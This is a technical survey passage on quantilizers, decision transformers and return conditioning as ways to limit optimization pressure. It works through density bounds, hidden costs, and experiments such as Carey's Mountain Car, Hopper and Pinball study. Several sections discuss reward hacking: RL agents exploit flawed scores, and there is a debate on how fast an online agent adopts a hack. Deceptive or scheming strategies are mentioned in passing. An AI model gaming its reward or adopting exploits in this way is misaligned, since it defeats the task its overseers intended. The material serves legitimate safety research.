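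In the paper's experiment, the language model Mixtral played a student, and a reinforcement learning agent played the teacher. The agent's divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats per episode, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to an automatic rater. The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and once both sides are silent, staying silent adds almost no divergence. With 20 nats the agents could make this silence nearly certain, and with 10 they achieved it part of the time. A judging model preferred the unmodified Mixtral's teaching to that of the 10-nat agents in 85% of comparisons, and to that of the 20-nat agents in 89%.

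A budget of 10 nats corresponds to q = 1/22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the agent's behavior was probably further from human behavior than from the base model's. This supports the claim that predictive models assign too much probability to simple, inhuman behavior. They acknowledge that the result doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing behavior tends to be simple, because silence is simple for other reasons.

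A commenter on a forum post of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested penalizing divergence at several scales, so that both each word and a summary of the text would have to look normal. The commenter noted that someone would have to test whether odd behavior has improbable summaries.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base model. It keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrators that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true hypothesis is among those kept, the model gives no action more probability than the demonstrators do. The chance that the true hypothesis is kept can be made as high as desired.

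This would also restore the density bound for conditioning if the formula divides by people's actual success rate q instead of the model's lower estimate of it. Each action's probability is then at most γ(a)/q, and the remaining probability again goes to asking for help. Forging gets no probability if one plausible hypothesis is that people never forge.

The requests for help become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But the method requires far too much computation to be practical, and Cohen and colleagues knew of no tractable approximation that they would trust where a catastrophe is possible. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets similar caution from a Bayesian agent that considers a very large negative reward possible, though the true environment never gives one. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has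 much to lose from novel schemes, so it avoids them. It can also hand control to a safe mentor.

### Demonstrators who know more than the policy

A policy that acts on a model's predictions can choose badly even if the model predicts the records perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. The records show only which box the expert opened and what was inside, so every opened box in them contains a prize. A policy trained on these records opens each box half the time and finds a frog in half of its attempts. Conditioning on getting a prize doesn't change the policy, because every record already has one.

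This violates an assumption behind Taylor's bound, that an action has the same expected hidden cost whoever takes it. The policy chooses each box exactly as often as the expert, so it satisfies the density bound even at q = 1. But if each frog has a hidden cost of 100, the expert's expected cost is zero and the policy's is 50. In a less artificial case, engineers delete a database table in 2% of sessions, always after a colleague has confirmed by phone that a backup exists. The log records the deletions but not the calls, so a policy trained on it deletes tables just as often, whether or not a backup exists.

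Over several steps, the policy also wrongly treats its own actions as evidence of what the expert knew. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, an expert picks the best of five slot machines 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. Each time a model of this expert pulls a machine, it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other, by six. If the machine doesn't pay out, the model divides those odds by three, so an unrewarded pull still doubles them. In two of the three sample runs they print, the policy settled mainly on a bad machine.

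The remedy is to treat the policy's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about what the expert knew. With this correction, the policy found the best machine in all three sample runs. The correction requires a causal model of the task, or an expert who can say what they would have done in the situations the policy reaches. Ortega and colleagues show that records alone aren't enough in general, even if they contain every possible sequence of events. They add that conditioning on a goal or a return fails in general for the same reason.

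The problem is negligible if the policy's observations soon reveal what the expert knew. According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), it is large when most of the evidence about the hidden fact comes from the expert's choices, for example when the expert acts predictably in a noisy environment. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends the analysis to hidden facts that change during an episode and that the expert only partly knows.

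In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting every time, and five had settings that only the experts knew. The model learned that the lock opens once someone has set the last switches, so it expected its own guesses to work. They stress that a larger model or more of the same data won't help with this error, but that retraining on the policy's own attempts will. After such retraining, the divergence between the model's predicted and actual chances of opening the lock fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

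Retraining on the policy's own attempts also replaces the quantilizer's base distribution, so the density bound is no longer relative to human behavior. An operator could avoid this by using the new attempts only to correct the predicted chances of success, P(E|h,a), while leaving γ unchanged. That would not remove the hidden harm of acting without the expert's knowledge.

Douglas and colleagues also consider it a defect that a conditioned model chooses each action as if ordinary players would make the later moves. They prove that repeated retraining removes this mismatch and leads to an optimal policy. In a deterministic environment, however, this way of choosing keeps successful trajectories in their base proportions, as it does with the digit generator.

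### When the base behavior is unsafe

Even when the model is exact and the policy sees everything the demonstrators saw, Carey places two conditions on the demonstrations. True performance is the proxy score U plus a hidden reward I, which is negative when an action does unrecorded harm. The first condition, which Carey calls k-adequate demonstration, is that the demonstrators' average hidden reward is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may leave a requirement out of the instructions but must then follow it when demonstrating. The second is the upper limit on hidden benefits discussed earlier, without which a quantilizer has no guarantee.

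If hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit doesn't, quantilizing is the wrong choice. A maximizer can lose at most the largest possible harm, and an imitator can lose at most k. Carey proves that one of these two always has the best guarantee.

Demonstrations can fail the first condition even if most demonstrators are careful, because conditioning selects among people as well as actions. Suppose 1% of the traders in the records commit fraud. If fraudsters meet a target 90% of the time and honest traders meet it 5% of the time, fraudsters account for 15% of successes. If the target is higher, so that fraudsters meet it half the time and honest traders once in 1,000 attempts, fraudsters account for 83%. The density bound holds in both cases, and the problem is that k already included the fraud.

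A prompt selects in the same way. Jermyn conceded that a language model prompted with a description of a good person might write as someone who only believes they are good. Carey observes in a forum note, *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), that a prompted language model can count as a quantilizer of human text, but with a very low q, equal to the chance that a person would have written that prompt. If a prompt has 50 tokens with an average probability of one in ten each, q is about 10⁻⁵⁰. The density bound then gives no protection, because it allows any continuation to become 10⁵⁰ times as likely as in ordinary text.

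Most of a prompt's improbability comes from arbitrary details of wording and is harmless, but the bound doesn't distinguish those details from the parts of the prompt that select for something dangerous. An operator can instead treat the prompted model as the base distribution, with q = 1 before any outcome conditioning. The bound is then useful only if k is small for text that follows that prompt. Someone could check this for a prompt that people have often written, but there is no human record to check against when the prompt asks for research nobody has done yet.

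### Whether added power costs equal safety

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn concluded more generally that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the generative model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. At q near 1, the system does what a good person would do, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe or solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Lowering q makes it imitate people more capable than any who are likely to exist, such as a great biologist on the best day of their life. At still lower q, it may imitate something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI posing as that biologist.

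Let s be the chance that a draw from γ solves the task, and k the expected hidden cost of a draw. An operator who carries out draws until one works incurs a total expected hidden cost of k/s. In a deterministic environment, a quantilizer with q = s succeeds at the first attempt, with an expected hidden cost of at most k/s. If all the harm comes from successful actions, the two costs are equal and Jermyn is right. If harm is unrelated to success, the quantilizer's cost is only k, which at s = 0.01 makes it 100 times safer per solved task than repeated imitation. Jermyn's claim therefore depends on harmful actions being concentrated among the high scorers, which is plausible for market manipulation but less so for ordinary carelessness.

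One forum reply argued that Jermyn had picked the wrong comparison. When the training distribution is safe and light filtering is enough, quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that optimize without a generative model. This seems right, given the density bound, but it limits the claim to tasks that people already solve fairly often. The commenter expected unsafe training data to matter more than the trade-off between filtering and safety.

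Marks suggested increasing the model's power gradually, by asking only for "fairly good" research while continued training on the model's own output raises the standard for "fairly good". Jermyn thought this was better than asking for superhuman work directly, but considered it quite possible that a continuous path leads from an average human to a dangerous system. The density bound does not rule out such a path, since the fractions multiply from round to round.

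Another commenter objected that the guarantee disappears if hidden cost has no upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. Taylor's theorem requires a limit only on the average cost under γ. But without a limit on each action's cost, nobody can learn k by watching people. An action with a probability of one in a billion and a cost of a trillion adds 1,000 to k, and a million records would have a 99.9% chance of not containing it.

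## How a decision transformer's return prompt relates to a top fraction

The decision transformer is the predictive policy that people most often compare to a quantilizer. Its operator enters a single return for the episode to reach, not a top fraction of outcomes, and whether the result is a quantilizer depends on how the operator chooses that return.

### What the model reads and predicts

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, rewrote each recorded episode as a sequence with three entries per step:

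R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …, R_T, s_T, a_T.

Here s is the state, a is the action and R_t is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the episode. R₁ is therefore the return of the whole episode, so the record of a good episode starts with a high number.

The model is trained on random stretches of K consecutive steps and learns to predict each action from everything before it in the stretch. K was 20 for most of the simulated robots and 30 or 50 for the Atari games. When the possible actions are a few button presses, the training loss is cross-entropy, the average of −ln of the probability the model gave the recorded action. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the records, so a perfectly trained model has learned the probability of each action given the history and the return that followed.

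For robot joints, which move by continuous amounts, Chen and colleagues trained the model to minimize the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions. The best prediction is then the average action, so the model always outputs that. If half the drivers who reached a given score swerved left around an obstacle and half swerved right, the model drives straight at it. This version can therefore take an action that the base distribution rules out, which a quantilizer never does. *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) replaced the single action with a bell curve over actions, which restores randomness but still peaks at the average action.

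At test time, the operator enters a target return and the starting state. The model picks an action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target before the next action. For example, the digit generator from earlier writes three random digits and scores their sum. With a target of 21, it might write a 9, which leaves 12, then a 5, which leaves 7, and finally a 7.

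The subtraction keeps the requested total fixed for the whole episode, as the telescoping proof requires. It also gives the model the total reward so far, even after the early steps have dropped out of its K-step window. Other information about those steps is lost. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer window helps because the model can identify which policy produced the actions. If the records mix careful and reckless players, a model with a short window may begin an episode playing like one and finish it playing like the other, and any density bound is then relative to this blended player.

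### One return selects a slice

Of the digit generator's 84 sequences that sum to at least 21, 28 sum to exactly 21. Given a target of 21, an exact model generates each of those 28 with probability 1/28, about 36 times its base probability, and never generates the 56 with higher sums. A 0.084-quantilizer averages 22.5 and makes no sequence more than 11.9 times its base probability. The single-return prompt therefore gives a lower average score and a weaker limit on hidden cost.

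In a deterministic environment, conditioning on a return of exactly r makes each trajectory with that return 1/P(r) times as likely, where P(r) is the base probability of that return. P(r) can be tiny even for a mediocre score. Suppose a game awards points in tens, except for a bug that awards seven. A target of 47 selects only episodes that used the bug, so a modest target doesn't guarantee ordinary behavior.

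With finely measured returns, such as the distance a simulated robot has run, almost no two episodes have the same return. The width of the slice then depends on how the network blends episodes with similar returns. The training loss doesn't determine this, so nobody can state a bound.

The slice and the top fraction coincide when the target is the highest return present, because "exactly r" and "at least r" then describe the same episodes. For the five plans used earlier, a target of 5 gives the 0.02-quantilizer. They also coincide whenever an episode can only succeed or fail. In one task that Chen and colleagues used, an agent scores 1 if it picks up a key in the first room and reaches a door in the third. Random actions succeeded 3.1% of the time. If the rooms are deterministic and the starting position is fixed, an exact model given a target of 1 would be a 0.031-quantilizer of random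 behavior.

Coarser return labels can also make the prompt match a top fraction. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) sorts returns into bins, gives each bin its own token, and conditions on the top bin. Because no bin lies above the top one, its token means that the return is at or above the bin's lower edge. If designers placed that edge at the 90th percentile, q would be 0.1. For the match to hold in a longer task, they would have to label every step with the bin of the whole episode's return and include past rewards in the model's input.

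### Drawing the return from the top fraction

An ordinary decision transformer, prompted with exact returns, can also act as a quantilizer if the operator chooses the returns at random in the right proportions:

1. Take the distribution of returns P(r) under the base distribution, from the given starting state.
2. Draw one return from its top fraction q, so that each return r above the threshold has probability P(r)/q and the threshold return gets whatever is left over.
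3. Enter that return as the target and run the whole episode, subtracting rewards as usual.

A trajectory τ has only one return, r, so it can occur only if the operator draws r. If r is above the threshold, the operator draws it with probability P(r)/q, and the model then produces τ with probability γ(τ)/P(r). Multiplying these gives τ a probability of γ(τ)/q, the same as under a quantilizer. The table shows this calculation for three of the seven returns in the digit generator's top 8.4%.

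| Return | Sequences with that return | Chance of drawing the return | Chance of each sequence, given the return | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 | 1/84 | 1 | 1/84 |
| 24 | 10 | 10/84 | 1/10 | 1/84 |
| 21 | 28 | 28/84 | 1/28 | 1/84 |

The draw also handles ties. To get the 0.05-quantilizer over the five plans, the operator asks for a return of exactly 5 in 40% of episodes and exactly 4 in the rest. Because the return distribution is specific to the starting state, q stays the same on easy and hard tasks.

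The same calculation gives a test for any other way of choosing targets. If the operator picks return r with probability w(r), each trajectory with that return becomes w(r)/P(r) times as likely. The density bound holds exactly when w(r) is at most P(r)/q for every return. A fixed target puts all of w on one return, so it satisfies the bound only if P(r) is at least q for that return.

An operator can also draw a new target at every step, as long as each draw comes from the returns that are still possible and meet the original cut-off. Averaged over the draws, each action then has its probability conditional on the threshold event. But if each draw comes from the top fraction of the returns still possible, the cut-off moves and the factors multiply, as they did when the digit generator's target was reset. This all assumes a deterministic environment, because randomness between decisions can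 break the density bound no matter how the operator picks the target.

The first step needs a model of returns. Chen and colleagues mostly trained their model to predict only actions, but *Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets* (2022) uses a loss that also trains the model to predict each return. If all episodes start in the same state, an operator doesn't need this model and can instead use the return of a random episode from the best tenth of the records.

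*Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) comes close to this procedure. On small grid worlds, it draws a target before each episode from a normal distribution, centered on 90 for the smallest grid, and finds that this works better than a fixed target. The paper speculates that one particular return biases the model toward particular goal locations, as selecting a slice would. However, the normal distribution is set by hand, so w(r) is not guaranteed to stay below P(r)/q.

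### Targets above anything in the records

Operators often prompt a decision transformer with a return higher than any in its training data. Chen and colleagues used about five times the highest recorded return as the target for two of their four Atari games. Such a return has probability zero under the base distribution, so applying Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero, and no value of q corresponds to the prompt.

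When the prompt requests a higher return than any in the data, the network still produces an action, which depends on how it generalizes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this an extrapolation request and notes that the training objective doesn't constrain the answer. A proof in *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) uses a deterministic two-step task in which the better action earns 1 at each step and the worse one earns 0. Every recorded episode takes one of each, in either order, and so returns 1. Even if the model fits these records perfectly, it starts with the worse action half the time if it treats a request for 2 like a request for 1, the nearest return in its data.

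Extrapolation sometimes works. In the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues got higher returns than any in the data by setting higher targets. Zheng and colleagues found that, before any online training, a simulated hopping robot's return rose with the target up to a point and then leveled off. Perhaps the network responds to every very high target with roughly the best behavior in its training data. That could resemble a quantilizer with a small q, but the operator wouldn't know the value of q.

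*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes a dilemma in which the target return should be large and also appear in the data, but no preset number does both adequately. Drawing the target from the top fraction of recorded returns guarantees that it appears in the data but gives up on exceeding those returns, as a quantilizer must. Even then, a mistake can push the target out of range partway through. If the digit generator is asked for 27 and writes an 8 first, it needs 19 from the remaining two digits, which can sum to at most 18.

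### Three ways to ask for a high score

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* lists three meanings for "condition on high reward". The first is conditioning on a fixed reward, such as 100, which Marks likens to a satisficer. This is tamer than the satisficer that makes as many paper clips as possible, because a model conditioned on 100 excludes plans that far exceed 100 and chooses among the ways people reached 100, in proportion to how often they used each.

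The second, which Marks favors and calls a quantilizer, is to pick a percentile of past rewards, such as the 95th, and condition on "getting that reward". Read literally, this also conditions on a single return, so it would select only the episodes at the lower edge of the top 5% and leave out everything better. Marks's later comments refer to rewards in the top 5% and to ranges of rewards, so Marks probably meant conditioning on the whole top fraction.

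The third option favors every high return, and favors higher ones more strongly. It gives each trajectory a probability proportional to γ(τ)·exp(κR(τ)), where R(τ) is its return and κ sets the strength. An appendix to the post connects this to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Call the weighted distribution p* and its normalizing constant Z. For any distribution p over trajectories, writing out the definition of KL divergence gives

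E_p[R] − KL(p‖γ)/κ = (ln Z − KL(p‖p*))/κ.

The left side is the average return minus a penalty for moving away from γ. The right side is largest when p = p*, so the weighted distribution is the best policy under that penalty.

The digit generator shows how far apart these options are.

| Request | Average sum | Probability of 9, 9, 9 | Largest increase for any sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 0.001 | 1 |
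| Exactly 22, the 95th percentile | 22 | 0 | 48 |
| Return drawn from the top 5% | 23.4 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Exponential weighting, κ = 1 | 25.3 | 0.25 | 253 |

If 9, 9, 9 is the disastrous output, conditioning on the literal percentile never produces it, but only by luck, since the disaster could just as well be one of the 21 sequences that sum to 22.

Exponential weighting has no fixed limit on how much it can favor a rare action. Suppose all actions score the same except one, which has a base probability of one in a million and scores 20 points more. With κ = 1, the weighted policy takes that action 99.8% of the time, while a 0.05-quantilizer takes it at most once in 50,000. The weighted policy also depends on the units of the score. Multiplying all scores by ten makes it favor high-scoring actions far more strongly but leaves the quantilizer unchanged. Marks was more nervous about this option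 than about the other two, and these calculations support that concern.

### Return sampling in the Multi-Game Decision Transformer

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues used the third option on a large scale. They trained one model on 41 Atari games, using records of reinforcement learning agents at every stage from beginner to expert, so any bound is relative to those agents and not to human players. Imitating the records directly wouldn't reliably give expert play because they contained so much poor play. A single target return also wouldn't suit all 41 games.

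"Multi-Game Decision Transformers" trains a model that predicts returns as well as actions. At every step, the model computes a probability for each return-to-go R from −20 to 100, and the program multiplies that probability by exp(10·(R + 20)/120). The program then samples a return from the reweighted distribution, and an action given that return. A return 12 points higher gets about 2.7 times the weight, and the top of the range gets about 22,000 times the weight of the bottom. Because these weights multiply the model's own probabilities, the sampling favors returns that are "high-but-plausible".

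With exponential weights, resetting the target by drawing a new return at each step does no harm, because the rewards already collected would multiply the weight of every remaining option by the same factor and can be left out. If each draw depends only on what has happened so far and not on earlier draws, the procedure carries out Ben Edelman's step-by-step method without separately estimating the expected weight. In a deterministic environment with an exact model, whole episodes then have probability proportional to γ(τ)·exp(R(τ)/12).

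The procedure makes no episode with a return in that range more than about 22,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, so it satisfies a density bound with q = 1/22,000. The resulting distribution is usually much closer to the base distribution than this bound requires. For example, if a game's returns only run from 0 to 12, no episode becomes more than 2.7 times as likely. The strength of selection therefore depends on how each game is scored, whereas a quantilizer would select the same fraction in every game. The program also discarded unlikely returns and actions before each draw, so it didn't follow the formula exactly.

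In a supplement, Lee and colleagues report that drawing 128 returns from the model and using the highest worked about as well. This would satisfy the density bound with q = 1/128 if it were done once at the start of an episode, with returns drawn at their predicted frequencies. But they did it at every step, and taking a maximum doesn't cancel the way exponential weights do, so the limit is a factor of 128 per decision, which multiplies over the episode. They also adjusted the temperature of the draws, which changes the predicted frequencies.

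Chen and colleagues had tried a stronger version in an experiment on finding short paths through a graph. They multiplied the predicted probability of each path length by a preference for short paths, raised to the tenth power. This weighting favored a one-step path over a ten-step path by ten billion to one, which is very close to plain optimization.

### When the model's own episodes join the records

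A decision transformer trained once has a fixed base distribution, but Zheng and colleagues' online version continues to train on its own attempts. It starts with a buffer of the highest-return episodes in the original data, so it has already selected a top fraction before it acts. In each round it plays an episode, adds it to the buffer and drops the oldest one. It labels the new episode with the return achieved, which usually differs from the return requested, and trains on the buffer again. For the simulated robots the buffer held 1,000 episodes, so after 1,000 attempts nothing from the original data would remain.

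The model drifts because it is prompted for high returns and the real environment determines which attempts earn them, not merely because it trains on new episodes. Korbak, commenting on Marks's post, pointed out that if a model generated whole episodes, including the rewards, and trained on all of them, the updates would cancel on average.

Marks suggested limiting the drift by keeping a fixed share of human episodes in the data, such as 50%. This helps very little if the percentile is calculated from the mixed data. Suppose the current policy makes some trajectories up to c times as likely as people do. In a half-and-half mixture they are up to (1 + c)/2 times as likely, and selecting the top fraction q raises that to (1 + c)/(2q). With q = 0.05, trajectories can be up to 20 times as likely as under human behavior after one round, 210 times after two and 2,110 times after three. If people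 use some top-scoring exploit once in a million episodes, an exact model uses it every time by the sixth round, compared with the fifth round without any human data.

The limit is finite only if f, the share of episodes that are the model's own, is smaller than q. It then equals (1 − f)/(q − f), which is 39 for q = 0.05 and f = 0.025. In a deterministic environment, taking the cut-off from human scores alone avoids this problem, as before, and keeps the factor at 20.

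Practitioners have mostly done the opposite. According to Štrupl and colleagues, earlier work on upside-down reinforcement learning drew its targets from the best quantile of returns in the buffer, which is the tail-sampling construction with a base distribution that changes over time. Zheng and colleagues tested a percentile of the returns in the buffer as the target, which is close to the literal version of Marks's second option. They found that the model learned less well with this target than with a fixed target of twice the expert's return. They measured only performance, so the result doesn't show which target is safer.

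Zheng and colleagues also found that online training weakens the prompt's effect. Before online training, the hopping robot's return followed the target over most of the range, but afterward it leveled off at a very low target, and changing the target made little difference. They suggest that the model may have concentrated on a single policy. An operator therefore can't restore the original behavior by requesting a lower return, and needs a saved copy of the original model.

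Newer methods abandon the conditional reading. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) adds reinforcement learning updates to the imitation loss. Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, drop the imitation loss and the relabeling with achieved returns, and report better results than earlier online decision transformers. They still enter a high target, but as an input to a policy trained to earn reward, which no longer learns what people or earlier policies did when they reached that target. A KL penalty ties the policy to a reference model, but they update the reference once every four policy updates, so the penalty doesn't keep the policy near the original data.

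### One exploit among 10,000 episodes

Marks expected an agent trained online to pick up bad behavior gradually. If it stumbled on a deceptive strategy, it would at first regard the strategy as unusual and use it only now and then, which would give people time to respond with negative feedback. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, disagreed in the comments, arguing that a model that learns how its environment works can change its behavior after one observation, as a mouse with a mental map of a maze goes straight to the food's new location after finding it there once. Gwern added that a model trained on language might not need even one observation, since someone could tell it about the exploit.

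Marks answered with an example in which a model has 10,000 past episodes in memory and is prompted for a reward in the top 5%. One episode happened to use a reward hack, which earns reward without doing the task, and scored far above the rest. If the model hacked whenever it was prompted for a top-5% reward, it would badly mispredict the other 499 of the 500 episodes in that group. Training should therefore raise the probability of hacking only slightly.

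Gwern replied that the one episode would change the model's estimate of rewards in general. Suppose past scores looked normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, and then one episode scores 10,000. The normal distribution is evidently wrong, and no one knows how much higher scores can go. Gwern argued that the true 95th percentile is now more likely to be near 10,000 than near the old figure, so the behavior would "flip instantaneously". A model prompted for a moderate score might also hack to gain control and then hold its score at exactly the requested level.

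Marks thought this misdescribed the training. An online decision transformer given a reward R learns to imitate past episodes that got R, not to maximize its chance of getting R. The program also computes the percentile from the stored episodes, so the percentile does not depend on the model's predictions about possible rewards.

In Marks's example, the arithmetic supports Marks. An exact model hacks with probability 1/500, which is 20 times the hack's frequency in the buffer and exactly the maximum the density bound allows at q = 0.05. The statistical argument for an instant flip is weak even if the model estimates the percentile. If 5% of episodes scored near 10,000, the chance of seeing only one in 10,000 tries would be below 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

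Hacking that spreads slowly at first can still speed up, though. Suppose the model fits its buffer exactly after every episode, and each new hack replaces an ordinary episode in the top 500. The second hack takes 500 episodes to appear, on average. Hacking reaches 10% of attempts after about 2,200 episodes and 100% after about 3,400. By the 10% mark, people have had about 50 hacked episodes to notice. That is plenty of warning if each episode is a week of running a company, but very little if each is a few seconds in a simulator.

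The outcome also depends on the target return. If the operator requests exactly the 95th-percentile reward, the hacked episode doesn't match, so the model doesn't copy it. If the operator requests twice the expert's return, as Zheng and colleagues did, the hacked episode may be the only one with a return near the target. A model that has learned that episode should then copy it at once. Gwern's prediction is therefore plausible for the online decision transformer as its designers ran it, though for a different reason from the one Gwern gave.

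Two of Gwern's other points still hold after Marks's correction. First, an agent that falls behind its target might "go for broke" and hack to catch up. If the only recorded episodes that recovered from so far behind were hacked, a correctly conditioned model will hack too, like the trader who manipulates whenever the market falls. Second, when outcomes involve chance, repeated conditioning approaches maximization, so after many rounds of training the agent comes to resemble the one Gwern described.

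Marks proposed experiments that could test the speed of the change, such as watching whether, and how suddenly, an online agent adopts a known exploit for unlimited points in the Atari game Qbert. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained models on problems with a checker that could be fooled. The measured gap between that checker and a secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, and part of the gap came from honest but buggy answers that the weak checker passed. No run within their budget produced a high rate of hacking. These results are consistent with a slow start, but the models weren't conditioned on a return, so they don't test the case that Marks and Gwern disagreed about.

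## Experiments on return conditioning and top-fraction imitation

Researchers often compare return-conditioned policies with top-fraction imitation, a baseline that trains a policy on only the highest-return episodes. This baseline is in effect a trained quantilizer, so the comparisons indirectly test the equivalence between conditioning and quantilizing.

### Why top-fraction imitation is a trained quantilizer

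Suppose a researcher has N recorded episodes and keeps only the best fraction q. Each kept episode's share of the data rises by a factor of 1/q, from 1/N to 1/(qN), and the share of the others falls to zero. A q-quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over all N episodes assigns the same probabilities. A student policy that imitates the kept episodes perfectly reproduces these probabilities if the environment is deterministic, all episodes start in the same state, and the policy sees the whole history.

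Many student policies choose actions from the current state alone. If the environment is deterministic and the state includes the time, a perfect student of this kind takes each action in each state as often as the selected episodes do. Harms that add up step by step therefore stay within Taylor's limit of k/q. But the student can start like one demonstrator and finish like another, so the limit doesn't cover harm that requires a particular combination of steps.

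The cost bound also depends on whether the fraction is counted in episodes or time steps. Chen and colleagues, who called the method percentile behavior cloning, kept the top share of time steps, ranked by their episode's return. Suppose 90% of a walking robot's episodes end in a fall after 100 steps and the rest last 1,000 steps. The top 10% of steps then come from the best 1.9% of episodes, and the cost bound is a factor of 53 instead of 10.

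A perfect return-conditioned policy, given the same threshold event, would have the same action probabilities as the perfect student and so the same average score. But policies with the same average score can have different action probabilities. For the five plans used earlier, the 0.1-quantilizer picks plan 4 with probability 0.8 and plan 5 with probability 0.2, for an average of 4.2. A policy that picks plan 5 with probability 0.8 and plan 1 with probability 0.2 also averages 4.2, but it makes plan 5 forty times as likely as the base distribution does.

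A direct test could use Russo's method of querying two models at recorded states to check whether the conditioned policy and the trained quantilizer assign the same action probabilities there. To check the density bound, a researcher could train a plain imitation model γ̂ on all the episodes, let the conditioned policy p act, and sum ln p(a|h) − ln γ̂(a|h) over each episode. In a deterministic environment with exact models, the telescoping product makes this total ln(1/q) for every episode from a given start, apart from ties (2.3 for q = 0.1). A higher total in any episode violates the density bound relative to γ̂, and totals that vary show that the policy has changed the proportions among successful trajectories.

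This test needs the policy's own episodes, because the records can't contain an act that no demonstrator performed, such as forging the price feed. It also needs policies that output probabilities, but some of the policies in the experiments below output only an average movement. These experiments measured scores instead.

### Quantilizers trained on human play

In 2019, Carey trained quantilizers by top-fraction imitation on three tasks in which the score given to the agent differed from the true goal. Two of the tasks were Mountain Car, in which a car sits between two hills, and Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling.

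| Task | Human demonstrations | Score given to the agent | True goal | Demonstrations in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right at each step | Finish quickly | 9 |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and travel far | 38 |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 4 |

Carey compared the quantilizers with imitation of all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the given score. The paper's methods give q values between 0.125 and 0.5, but its results are labeled 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

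The reinforcement learning agents earned high given scores but low true rewards on all three tasks. One stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line, one leaned forward and fell over, and one trapped the pinball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents on each task.

The 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Their advantage over the reinforcement learning agents on those two tasks therefore came from staying close to human play, and selecting the top fraction reduced it.

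Carey had expected quantilizing to work best on Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks that satisfied the theorem's condition on hidden benefits. But the given score there showed no clear trend as q fell. An exact quantilizer's expected score can never fall when q does, so the trained policies were probably poor approximations. That is unsurprising if the top 1% contained about four games, and it makes the result better evidence about training on very little data than about quantilizers.

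In Mountain Car, the given score rose as q fell, so the selection worked, but true performance still got worse. This is expected when a score partly rewards the wrong thing. A human who lingered on the right could outscore one who drove straight to the finish.

Hopper had the most data, and among the human players, leaning forward was associated with good performance. Even this successful policy wasn't an exact quantilizer. Separate networks predicted whether each of three joints should move backward, forward or not at all, and the program used the average of each prediction. As with the decision transformer's averaged movements, the result may be an action that none of the players took, and the density bound doesn't cover such actions.

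### The decision transformer against four fractions

In a 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues asked whether a decision transformer simply imitates a high-return subset of its data. They compared it with policies trained to imitate the top 10%, 25%, 40% and 100% of the records. Their robot data came from D4RL, a collection of recorded behavior for simulated robots, on which an expert scores 100. On Atari, a professional player scores 100 and random play scores 0.

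| Data | Decision transformer | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, average of eight datasets | 56.1 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.1 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The Decision Transformer paper concludes from its robot results that the model can focus on a particular subset of the data after training on all of it. On Atari, where the experiments used only 1% of the available records, the paper suggests that the model did better than top-fraction imitation because even episodes unlike the requested one helped it generalize. The paper also counts not having to choose the best fraction in advance as an advantage, although someone still has to choose a target return.

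The near-tie on D4RL is weaker evidence for the equivalence than it looks, because differences in opposite directions cancel in the average. On records of a hopping robot in training, the decision transformer scored 82.7 and top-10% imitation scored 70.6. On the corresponding records of a reaching arm, the scores were 18.0 and 33.1. The mean absolute difference across the eight datasets is about 5 points. The paper's eight decision transformer scores also average 54.9, not the printed 56.1, though this is still close to the 56.7 for top-10% imitation.

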